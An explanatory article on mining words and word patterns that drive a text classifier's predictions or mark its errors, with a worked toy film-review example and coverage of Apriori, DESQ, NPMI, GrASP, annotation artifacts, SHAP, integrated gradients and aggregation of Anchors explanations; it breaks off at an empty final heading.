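# Mining text patterns that drive a model's predictions or mark its errors

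## Text patterns, predictions and errors

Pattern mining for model explanation means searching a large collection of texts for recurring words and word combinations that help people understand how a language-processing model behaves. Some patterns push the model toward a particular output, while others appear mostly in texts that the model gets wrong. Developers look for both kinds because a list of patterns can be short enough to read, and anyone can check a pattern by searching the texts for it.

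The simplest setting is text classification, in which a classifier takes a text and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative review. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labeled with the correct class. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls these human labels gold labels. The classifier's prediction is the class it returns, and an error is a text whose prediction differs from its gold label.

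Before the model can process a text, a program splits it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, but language models mostly use subwords, fragments that can combine to form new words, because no vocabulary of whole words is ever complete (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). In the examples below, every word is one token.

### Ten reviews and a crude classifier

This example uses ten invented film reviews and a classifier that only adds up a score. A review gets +2 if it contains "great", +1 for "fun", −2 for "bad" and −2 for "boring". All other words count for zero. The classifier predicts positive if the total is above zero and negative if it is below. Real classifiers are far less transparent, but here it helps to know exactly which words affect the predictions.

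| No. | Review | Gold label | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great cast and a clever story | positive | +2 | positive |
| 2 | great fun from start to finish | positive | +3 | positive |
| 3 | the cast is great | positive | +2 | positive |
| 4 | fun and full of heart | positive | +1 | positive |
| 5 | boring from start to finish | negative | −2 | negative |
| 6 | bad jokes and a boring plot | negative | −4 | negative |
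| 7 | so boring i fell asleep | negative | −2 | negative |
| 8 | not a great film | negative | +2 | positive |
| 9 | not bad at all | positive | −2 | negative |
| 10 | fun title but i fell asleep | negative | +1 | positive |

The classifier gets seven reviews right and fails on reviews 8, 9 and 10.

### What counts as a pattern

A pattern is a condition on a text that a program can check by matching. Its support is the number of texts in the corpus that meet the condition, so a word that occurs three times in one review counts only once. Single words are the simplest patterns. For example, "great" has a support of 4 and "boring" has a support of 3.

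An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, usually called a bigram when n is two and a trigram when n is three (Singh, 2024, *N-Grams and Language Models*, lecture slides). "Fell asleep" is a bigram with a support of 2. N-grams keep word order, which often matters for meaning, but one extra word can prevent a match. Review 8 denies that the film is great, but an "a" separates "not" from "great", so the bigram "not great" has a support of zero here. A skip-gram allows gaps, so "not … great" has a support of 1 as a skip-gram.

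An itemset is a set of words that all occur in the same text, in any order. The bigram "great cast" matches only review 1, while the itemset {great, cast} also matches "the cast is great". The term comes from data mining. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) applies it to text by treating each text as a transaction, like a shopping basket, and each word as an item.

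Regular expressions describe strings of characters. In the Jurafsky and Martin chapter, `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour", and `cat|dog` matches either "cat" or "dog". Regular expressions are flexible but easy to get wrong. Searching the ten reviews for the verb "is" with the expression `is` gives three matches, because "finish" contains the same two letters. Adding word boundaries, `\bis\b`, leaves the one intended match. Regular expressions can also be features of a classifier. The spam filter SpamAssassin, Jurafsky and Martin's example, uses one that matches mentions of suspiciously large sums of money.

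Hedderich and colleagues combine words with logical operators. "And" requires all of its parts, while "exactly one of" requires one and no more. This second operator suits synonyms and spelling variants, as in "what" together with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour". It is stricter than the "or" of a regular expression. The expression `bad|boring` matches four reviews, but exactly one of "bad" and "boring" matches three, because review 6 contains both words. The operators can also be nested, as in "not" and (exactly one of "great" and "bad"). This pattern has a support of 2 and matches two of the three errors. The word "not" alone matches the same two reviews, but the longer pattern gives a better hint of what went wrong.

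A richer pattern language produces more candidates. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Even plain n-grams are numerous. Singh notes that Google released about a billion of them in 2006, each one to five words long and occurring at least 40 times in a trillion words of text.

### Four relations between a pattern and a model

Calling "boring" an important pattern for the review classifier could mean several things. The word may be associated with the gold label, so that people who write it mostly dislike the film. It may be associated with the model's prediction. The claim may instead be about influence, which is how much the model's output changes when the word is present. Or the word may be associated with errors. These claims are easy to confuse, partly because the gold label, the prediction and the influence all agree for "boring", though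 they don't for other patterns in the corpus.

| Pattern | Support | Gold label positive | Predicted positive | Effect on score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| cast | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| fell asleep | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bad | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| not | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

"Cast" occurs in two reviews, both positive and both classified correctly. A simple count would rank it high among positive patterns, but deleting it changes no score. It just happens to appear alongside "great". "Fell asleep" is a good sign that the writer disliked the film, but the classifier has no weight for it and so labels review 10 positive. "Bad" lowers the scores of both reviews that contain it, although one of the writers was paying a compliment.

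The model misclassifies both reviews that contain "not", one as a false positive and the other as a false negative. These errors occur because the word has no effect on the score, although negation should change the prediction.

Software may let users switch between gold labels and predictions with one setting. For example, the Python package *text_explainability* (Robeer, 2021) has a function that lists the most frequent tokens for each label, using either the labels in the dataset or the ones the model predicts. A list by gold label describes the data, so it would be the same for any classifier.

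Hedderich and colleagues illustrate error patterns with five questions about a picture. A model fails on "How many ducks are in the picture?", "What are the ducks eating?" and "How many roosters are in the puddle?", but answers two other questions about ducks correctly. "Ducks" is the more frequent pattern, but it occurs in two errors and two correct answers, while the pair "how, many" occurs only in errors. A natural reading is that the model cannot count. Such a model might answer "two" for one picture and "seven" for the next and be wrong both times, so the phrase can mark errors without pushing the model toward any particular answer.

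A model can also make correct predictions using words unrelated to the subject, which is arguably more worrying because test scores don't reveal it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but an explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after people had removed many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Searching the held-out errors would probably not have identified "Posting" as a problem,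 because the word nearly always predicted the right class in that data.

Hedderich and colleagues found what may be a milder case in a model that answers questions about images. Questions containing "who", "took" and a word such as "photo" look hard, but the model gets nearly all of them right because the answer is almost always "photographer". Their method finds correlations, so it can't establish that the phrase itself drives the answer, though it very likely does.

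### Explaining one prediction

In the toy classifier, a word's influence can be read directly from its weight. A large neural network has millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a word such as "boring". Researchers therefore estimate influence from the network's inputs and outputs or from its gradients, usually for one prediction at a time. An attribution is a score for how much one token contributed to one prediction.

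LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a classifier's prediction for a single text. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, using a limited number of words and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe how the classifier behaves on texts close to the original.

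SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Add the tokens one at a time, note how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. For token i in a set F of tokens, the score is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

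where f(S) is the model's expected output given only the tokens in S. The scores add up to the gap between the model's average output and its actual prediction.

For example, suppose a better review classifier gives 0 to an empty text, −1 to "not", −2 to "bad" and +1 to "not bad". If "not" comes first, it contributes −1 and "bad" then adds 2. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −2 and "not" then adds 3. Averaged over the two orders, "not" gets +1 and "bad" gets 0. The total is right, but the zero makes "bad" look irrelevant, and neither score shows the effect of combining the words, which is the interesting part.

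Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input number. This takes little compute, but the slope can be zero at an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the function is flat from x = 1 onward, so the slope at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance. In the example, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1. For text, the baseline can be an input made of zeros.

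Even well-founded methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while the averaging rule behind SHAP splits it equally. The researchers concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

### From one prediction to a whole corpus

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole corpus. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *ExplainReduce* that building one by explaining every prediction easily produces hundreds or thousands of explanations, more than users can take in. Many of these explanations repeat one another, and none is unique, since several simple models may fit the same prediction about equally well. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that features that matter globally may not matter for a given text,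 and vice versa.

Hedderich and colleagues applied Anchors, a method that explains single predictions by sets of words, to the errors of a model that finds names in text. Anchors ran for several days and returned about 4,100 distinct patterns, many of them redundant or overly specific. Their own method, Premise, searches all the texts together and returned 190 patterns.

One response is to keep local explanations but show fewer of them. Ribeiro and colleagues score each word by its weights across all the explanations, then pick a few texts whose explanations together cover the most important words. Seppäläinen and colleagues choose a small set of local models so that as many data points as possible have at least one that fits. In many of their problems, five local models were enough to imitate the original model faithfully. Their examples use numerical vectors, though, and it isn't obvious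 that the explanations for a corpus with thousands of distinct words could be reduced as much.

*EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is about detecting chatbots that pose as customers. Attributions for one message are hard to judge because nobody knows which words ought to give away a chatbot, whereas a reader of a review can agree that "boring" should affect the prediction. A summary list for the whole corpus may have little to do with the message at hand. As a compromise, the method groups phrases by what the speaker is doing, such as stating a preferred hotel area, and adds up attributions within each group. For a new message, the operator sees only the phrases from the relevant groups.

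A corpus also cannot support a fully global explanation. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation fitted to a sparse sample of inputs may miss the model's true logic, because some interactions between features appear only when the sample covers a substantial part of the possible inputs. For example, the toy classifier would look much better than it is on a sample of ten reviews that never contain "not".

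### How a miner gets from texts to a short list

Pattern miners analyze the whole corpus from the start. Their details vary considerably, but they usually generate candidate patterns, score them, remove redundant ones and check what remains.

In the toy corpus, 25 n-grams have a support of at least 2. What the resulting list shows depends on how the miner scores these candidates. If it uses their association with negative gold labels, "fell asleep" scores high. If it uses the effect of deleting them, "fell asleep" scores zero, and if it uses errors, "not" ranks first.

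The n-grams are highly redundant even at this size. Ten of the 25 are "from start to finish" or parts of it, and six more are "i fell asleep" or parts of it. Grouping n-grams that match exactly the same reviews leaves 11 groups. Testing for statistical significance alone doesn't remove the redundancy on real data. Hedderich and colleagues write that methods which keep every significant pattern find many hundreds of thousands of them, even in small datasets.

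The surviving patterns still need checking, because a large search will find some by luck. If two reviews are drawn at random from the ten, the chance that both are errors is 1 in 15, so among a thousand unrelated candidates with a support of 2, about 67 would look as bad as "not" by luck. To check a pattern, an analyst can count errors again on fresh texts, edit the pattern out and rerun the model, or retrain the model on more examples that contain the pattern and see whether the errors go away. The first two checks would give different results for "not". The model would probably make more errors on fresh reviews with negation, but deleting the word would not change any of its predictions.

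## Patterns that co-occur with a label or a prediction

A pattern co-occurs with a prediction if the model makes that prediction more often for texts containing the pattern than for texts in general. Checking this requires only the texts and the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier, including one whose weights are secret. Choosing which patterns to check is harder, because there are billions of possible word combinations, too many to test one by one.

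### Pruning the search with Apriori

In *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, Agrawal and Srikant (1994) solved this problem for shop receipts with an algorithm called Apriori. It relies on the fact that a set of items can't be more frequent than any of its parts. Every text that contains {great, cast} also contains "great", so if a word is rare, the program can skip every combination that includes it.

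Apriori scans the corpus once for each itemset size. The search runs as follows on the ten film reviews, with a minimum support of 2.

| Words in the set | Candidates counted | Frequent sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 105 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the 30 distinct words occur in only one review, so the second pass pairs up just the other 15. The program sorts the words in each pair alphabetically and builds sets of three by joining frequent pairs that differ only in their last word. For example, {a, and} and {a, great} give {a, and, great}. Before counting this set, the program checks the pairs inside it and finds that {and, great} is not frequent, because the two words occur together only in review 1. It therefore drops the set without searching the reviews for it. The search ends with {finish, from, start, to}, after counting 141 candidates out of the 31,930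 possible sets of up to four words.

Agrawal and Srikant measured speedups over earlier algorithms of about three times on small problems and more than ten times on large ones. The speedup depends on the support threshold, but any practical threshold excludes a phrase that occurs in only three of 100,000 texts, even if it flips the model's prediction every time.

### Word order and gaps

Frequent sequence mining, unlike itemset mining, keeps word order. It also lets the user limit the length of a pattern and the gaps inside it. *DESQ* (Beedkar and Gemulla, 2016) expresses such limits in a small language based on regular expressions, where a dot matches any word and parentheses mark the words that go into the pattern. For example, `(.){3,5}` matches n-grams of three to five words, and `(.)[.{0,3}(.)]+` matches skip-grams with at most three words in each gap. Words matched outside the parentheses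 serve only as context, so a user can look for verb phrases between two names and get back "lives in" without the names.

DESQ can also replace words with broader categories. "Is" generalizes to "be" and then to VERB, and a footballer's name generalizes to PERSON. This lets DESQ find patterns such as "PERSON be NOUN", which matches 2,199 sequences in a New York Times corpus even though the literal phrase never appears there.

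These constraints break Apriori's rule that a part is at least as common as the whole. "From start to finish" has a support of 2 in the film reviews, but "from start finish" has a support of zero if the user allows no gaps. DESQ instead uses two weaker facts that still hold. A sequence can't occur in more texts than its rarest word does, and as the program builds a sequence from left to right, the number of texts that match the part built so far can't rise.

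The simpler of the system's two algorithms, DESQ-COUNT, uses the first fact. It lists the allowed sequences in each text, leaves out any with a rare word, and counts the rest. DESQ-DFS uses both facts. It extends one beginning at a time, remembers where it stopped in each text, and abandons a beginning once too few texts match. On 21.6 million sequences from the New York Times, the two algorithms took about the same time when the constraints were selective. With looser constraints, which produce many candidates per text, DESQ-DFS was up to 14 times faster.

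### Confidence and NPMI

Once the frequent patterns are mined, each one is scored by how closely it goes with a prediction. The score that is easiest to interpret is confidence, the share of texts with the pattern that get the prediction. If a phrase occurs in 50 of 1,000 texts and the model labels 45 of those 50 positive, its confidence is 90%. That figure has to be compared with the share of all texts that the model labels positive. If that share is also 90%, texts with the phrase are no more likely than average to be labeled positive.

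Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by dividing the confidence by the overall share of the prediction and taking the logarithm. Normalized PMI, or NPMI, then rescales the result:

NPMI(s; y) = log[ P(y | s) / P(y) ] / −log P(s, y)

where s is the pattern, y the prediction and P(s, y) the share of all texts that have both. The score is −1 if the two never occur together, 0 if they are independent and 1 if neither occurs without the other. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, use it to filter n-grams from DESQ-COUNT before testing them for influence.

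If half of all 1,000 predictions are positive, the phrase above has a PMI of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. Dividing by −ln(0.045) = 3.10 gives an NPMI of about 0.19. The table compares this phrase with others.

| Texts with the phrase | Predicted positive | Confidence | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.13 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.19 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 0.23 |
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 0.34 |
| 500 | 500 | 100% | 1.00 |

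Even if the model labels all 50 texts containing the phrase positive, the phrase scores only 0.23, because NPMI penalizes rarity. A common phrase scores higher even if its association with the prediction is much weaker. That suits someone who wants to know which phrases account for most of a model's predictions. It seems less suitable for finding shortcuts, since a rare phrase that always gets the same prediction may be one.

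Plain PMI has the opposite fault. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) points out that a strict ranking by PMI puts words that occur only once at the top. Researchers usually avoid this with a somewhat arbitrary frequency cutoff.

### Scoring millions of patterns

The more patterns a search tests, the more it finds that co-occur with a prediction by chance. If half of all predictions are positive, then among a million patterns that are unrelated to the prediction and occur in five texts each, about 31,000 would occur only in texts predicted positive, which gives them a confidence of 100%.

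NPMI doesn't solve this, because it depends only on proportions. A phrase in 10 of 200 texts with 9 positive predictions also scores 0.19, on a fifth of the evidence. Gardner and colleagues use a statistical test that takes the count into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those cases with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. The phrase with 45 positive predictions out of 50 has a z of 5.7, and the one with 9 out of 10 has a z of 2.5. For low counts, an exact test such as Fisher's is safer. Some methods for mining error patterns use Fisher's test as a filter.

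At an error rate of 1%, the z threshold for a single test is about 2.3. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so about 280 unrelated words could have passed by chance. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests and raises the threshold to about 5. The phrase with a z of 5.7 would pass, but it would fail if there were ten million candidates, because the threshold would then be 6.

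A pattern found in a longer search therefore needs a higher z to pass, but a developer can partly offset this by splitting the corpus. If the miner searches one half and tests only its best 100 patterns on the other, the correction covers 100 tests and the required z drops to 3.7. The phrase would occur in about 25 of the held-out texts and, if the rate stayed at 90%, would pass with a z of 4.0.

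### GrASP: patterns made of word attributes

Counting exact words misses patterns that people see easily. "Opponents often argue that the open primary is unconstitutional" and "Prof. Smith suggested that affirmative action devalues the accomplishments of the chosen" both make a claim about a debate topic, and they share a structure but almost no words. *GrASP* (Shnarch, Levy and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm to find such structures. For these sentences, it could return a pattern made up of, in order, a noun, a verb of expressing, the word "that", a noun related to the topic, and a sentiment word.

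GrASP needs two sets of texts, one with the phenomenon of interest and one without. It first gives every word a list of attributes, including its lemma (dictionary form), part of speech and hypernyms (broader terms, such as "express" for "argue"). Users can add their own attributes, for example whether a word appears in a medical lexicon.

The program then ranks the attributes by information gain, the number of bits that knowing whether a text has the attribute tells us about its class:

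IG = H(Y) − H(Y | pattern), where H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Shnarch and colleagues dropped attributes found in fewer than 0.5% of the texts, skipped those too closely correlated with a better one, and kept the best 100 as an alphabet. The program extends a pattern by adding an attribute from this alphabet, either as a new word on the right, which turns [noun] into [noun][verb], or to the last word, which turns [noun] into [noun that is also the object]. After each round it keeps the 100 most informative patterns. Patterns can be up to five words long, and a match must follow the pattern's order and fit within a window of ten words.

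The researchers tested the patterns as inputs to a simple classifier that looked for claims in Wikipedia articles, where only 2.5% of the candidate sentences contained one. Among its five top-ranked sentences per topic, 41.7% were correct, compared with 30.0% using single attributes alone and 25.5% for a neural network. Ignoring word order lowered the pattern classifier's score by 7.6 percentage points and removing the window lowered it by 10.3, so the patterns' structure seems to matter. For finding evidence from studies, however, the advantage over single attributes disappeared beyond the first few results.

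GrASP's greedy search can easily discard, at the first step, a word that matters only in combination with others. "Not" occurs in one positive and one negative film review, and the other eight reviews are evenly split, so the word's information gain about the gold label is zero. GrASP would rank it last, and with a limited alphabet it might never try "not … great".

### What people do with the patterns

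In *GrASP*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2022) released the first public version of the algorithm as a Python library, with a web page that shows each pattern's matches. They used it to study a system that translates English into German. From 13,000 translations with human quality scores, they took the best quarter as one set and the worst quarter as the other. Sixty patterns picked out easy inputs with a precision (the same quantity as confidence) of at least 80%. Many came from software instructions, with words such as "click" and "select" or the sign ">". Hard inputs had less in common, and only 16 patterns picked them out with a precision above 60%. One of these was an adjective followed by two nouns, as in "new blog entry", where either the blog or the entry could be new.

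This analysis does not separate the words from the kind of document they come from. The researchers noticed from the patterns that their data mixed software texts with reviews. "Click" may be easy to translate, or it may just appear in manuals with short, repetitive sentences.

In another test they used the newsgroup posts on religion in which Ribeiro and colleagues had found the misleading word "Posting". GrASP produced 133 patterns, and the researchers marked 40 as irrelevant to the subject, including people's names and the word "cheers". They removed every training post that matched any of the 40 and trained a new classifier. On other newsgroup posts, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on the same number of unfiltered posts (80.0% against 81.0%), but on web pages about religion it was more accurate (72.5% against 67.4%). This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because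 each classifier had only five runs and the standard deviations were three to six points.

Patterns can also overlap, which makes a ranked list hard to interpret. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) gives the example "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant." Its illustrative classifier adds 1.2 for a positive word, here "better", but subtracts 0.4 for "nothing" and 0.9 for "nothing" followed by a positive word. An explanation ranked by size of contribution would put "better" first, although the other two patterns more than cancel it. The prediction is positive because of "hot sausages", which adds 0.5.

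### Gold labels, predictions and influence

The table shows how much information each of four patterns from the film reviews gives about the gold label and about the prediction, along with the pattern's effect on the classifier's score.

| Pattern | Gain about gold label (bits) | Gain about prediction (bits) | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.12 | 0.42 | +2 |
| boring | 0.40 | 0.56 | −2 |
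| cast | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| fell asleep | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0 |

Mining patterns against gold labels describes only the data, so "fell asleep" ranks well above "great". The score for "fell asleep" drops almost to zero when the patterns are mined against predictions, which reflect the model's behavior.

"Cast" still gets 0.17 bits in the predictions column, despite having no effect. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix this. If we changed the classifier so that "cast" added 2 to the score, the word would have as much influence as "great". But the ten predictions and every co-occurrence score would stay the same, because both reviews with the word are already positive. We can't distinguish the two classifiers from counts alone; we have to change a text and run the model again.

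### Annotation artifacts

The best-known patterns found by co-occurrence come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

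*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer, even though the correct answer is supposed to depend on the premise too. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it got about 53%.

To find out how, the researchers ranked words by PMI with each gold label, adding 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate. "Nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, as was "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was too, probably because so many photos showed dogs. Entailed sentences contained general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample answer for two dogs running through a field was that there are animals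 outdoors. Researchers call such traces of how people wrote the data annotation artifacts. Each one is rare. In SNLI, none of the top five words for contradiction occurred in more than 3.2% of contradictions.

These lists describe the dataset. To study models, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. Three neural models that read both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second. The models probably relied on the same clues as the classifier, although questions without an obvious clue may also be harder for other reasons.

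Deleting examples doesn't easily fix the problem either. If a developer removes all contradictions that contain "no", the word is left mostly in the other two classes and becomes a clue for those instead.

Researchers have continued to find artifacts of this kind since 2018. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports them in datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar artifacts. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model for SNLI associated "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction, at an average confidence of 0.84.

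### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. They call a task with this property a competency problem. Most people would agree that "cat" is a bad reason to predict a contradiction, but Gardner and colleagues also object to relying on "amazing" in a film review, because negation or sarcasm can reverse it. They accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but they object to treating success with it as evidence that a machine understands language.

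Real datasets will rarely meet this standard. Suppose a word is equally likely in positive and negative texts, but writers discard a fraction r of the negative ones. The positive share among texts with the word is then 1/(2 − r), or 56% if r is 0.2. Collecting more texts doesn't change that share, but it makes the bias easier to detect. With a threshold of z = 5, about 2,000 texts with the word are enough to detect it.

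In SNLI the test flagged far more words than PMI had, including frequent words only weakly correlated with a label, such as "for" and "to". To see whether a model had learned these weaker correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave it single words as input. The model's average probability for a class was higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that class than for the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. This is evidence that the words influence the model's predictions, which the counts couldn't provide, but one-word inputs are unnatural and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

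Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is both too little and potentially too much. In their example of four training texts, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative texts, but a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then fail on "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would leave the model nothing to learn from these four texts. They also think models need some of these correlations as default assumptions to understand text, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

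In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label, two properties that the competency view treats as one. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the sentiment. Negation, if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews, predicts nothing by itself, although adding or removing it changes the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are harmful takes knowledge of the task. This seems right, and it means that a person has to judge the patterns a miner finds.

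*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to describe how a word relates to a label. Necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the word were different, and sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would produce the label. A director's name is low on both. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, so even a perfect model has to use it.

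The two kinds of word need different checks. A developer can swap one director's name for another and expect the same prediction. Swapping out "not" should often change the prediction, so the developer needs texts that keep the word but have different correct labels. Those texts will also differ in other ways. Joshi and colleagues show how much such differences matter for another suspected shortcut, predicting entailment whenever two sentences share most of their words. They compared pairs with high overlap but no entailment from two sources, and the same model scored 56.2% on pairs from a purpose-built test set and 93.6% on pairs from ordinary examples. The purpose-built set contained constructions that were rare in the training data, so the model's low score there may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

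## Word attributions added up over a whole corpus

Attribution methods measure a word's influence more directly than co-occurrence counts do, but only for one text at a time. To rank words for the whole model, a program applies an attribution method to every text in a corpus and combines each word's scores into one number.

A text's SHAP scores add up to the gap between the model's prediction and its average output, so a word's total over a corpus is its share of the combined gap. But positive and negative scores can cancel. If "not" raises the output for one review by 2 and lowers it for another by 2, its total is zero, although it changed both. Adding absolute values avoids this, but then small errors accumulate. Suppose estimation errors give "the" a score of about 0.01, positive or negative, each time it occurs. After 20,000 occurrences its total is 200, while a word that really moves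 the output by 1 but occurs only 40 times has a total of 40.

Averaging over occurrences has the opposite problem. A word that occurs once and gets a high score by luck will rank above words whose influence is well established. Dropping all rare patterns isn't a good answer either, since some of them describe a small part of the data accurately, as *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) argues.

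### Anchors

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, compared several ways of combining scores. They started from Anchors, a 2018 method by the researchers behind LIME, which reduces each word's score to a yes or no. A word is an anchor if the model usually makes the same prediction when a program keeps the word and randomly changes the rest of the text. Formally, word w at position i of text d is an anchor if

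Pr[ f(x) = f(d) | w stays at position i ] ≥ τ

where f is the model, x is a randomly changed copy of d, and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. To make the copies, the program hides some of the words and has a small language model fill the gaps, drawing each replacement from the 500 words it considers most likely.

An anchor is enough to keep a prediction in place, but the prediction may stay the same without it. In the film review "great fun from start to finish", "great" is probably an anchor for the crude classifier, because it adds 2 to the score and few random replacements of the other words would cancel that. Yet deleting "great" doesn't change the prediction, since "fun" keeps the score above zero.

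The definition also works poorly if a model labels almost any random text as harmless, because nearly every word in a harmless text then passes the test, even "the".

### Four ways to combine the same anchors

For each word and class, Mor and colleagues count how often the word is an anchor in texts that the model assigns to the class (A⁺) and how often it occurs there without being one (A⁻). The simplest score is the square root of A⁺, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for LIME. Within one class, it ranks words in the same order as their raw anchor counts. The average score, A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻), is the share of a word's occurrences that are anchors.

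A third score multiplies the root by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes. A word that is an anchor for only one class keeps its full score, while the most evenly spread word gets a score of zero. This would remove "the" if it were an anchor equally often for every class. Mor and colleagues found that most words are anchors for at most one class, so the factor changes little.

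Their own score treats some of the anchors as mistakes. It assumes that a fraction α of anchor positions contain words drawn from a distribution q of truly influential words. The other anchor positions, and all non-anchor positions, contain words drawn from a background distribution p. The values of p and q that make the corpus most likely are

p(w) = A⁻(w) / ΣA⁻

q(w) = (1/α) × A⁺(w) / ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × p(w)

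where the sums run over all words. The program ranks words by q. Some values come out negative, so it smooths them in a way that preserves the order.

The table compares three words in an invented corpus with a total of 1,000 anchor and 100,000 non-anchor occurrences, with α set to 0.5, the value Mor and colleagues used.

| Word | Occurrences | As anchor | Root | Average | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
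| the | 20,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| broke | 40 | 30 | 5.5 | 0.750 | 0.060 |
| tipping | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

The root ranks "the" first, though "the" is an anchor in only 0.5% of its occurrences. The average ranks "tipping" first, though it occurs only once. The probabilistic score ranks "broke" first. "The" makes up 10% of the anchors, but it also makes up 19.9% of the non-anchor words. If half of the anchors are mistakes, and mistakes fall on words in proportion to how common they are, then mistakes alone would make "the" 9.95% of all anchors, close to its actual 10%.

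This result depends on α. If α were above about 0.65, meaning that fewer than 35% of anchors are mistakes, "the" would rank first again. There is no obvious way to know the right value for a new model.

The lists from real reviews look much like the example. For toy reviews that the model classified as genuine rather than spam, the average ranked rare words such as "tipping", "mouths" and "files" highly. The root's top ten included "the", "to", "this" and "was". The probabilistic score replaced these with words such as "waste" and "price", though it kept "it" and "but". In tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" was among the root's top 20 words for positive sentiment but fell below 750th place under the probabilistic score.

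The spam detector's top words for spam were "great", "love" and "loves", and its top words for genuine reviews included "small", "broke" and "disappointed". These lists suggest that it learned mostly to separate praise from complaints, which is a risky way to detect spam.

### Dividing by frequency plus a constant

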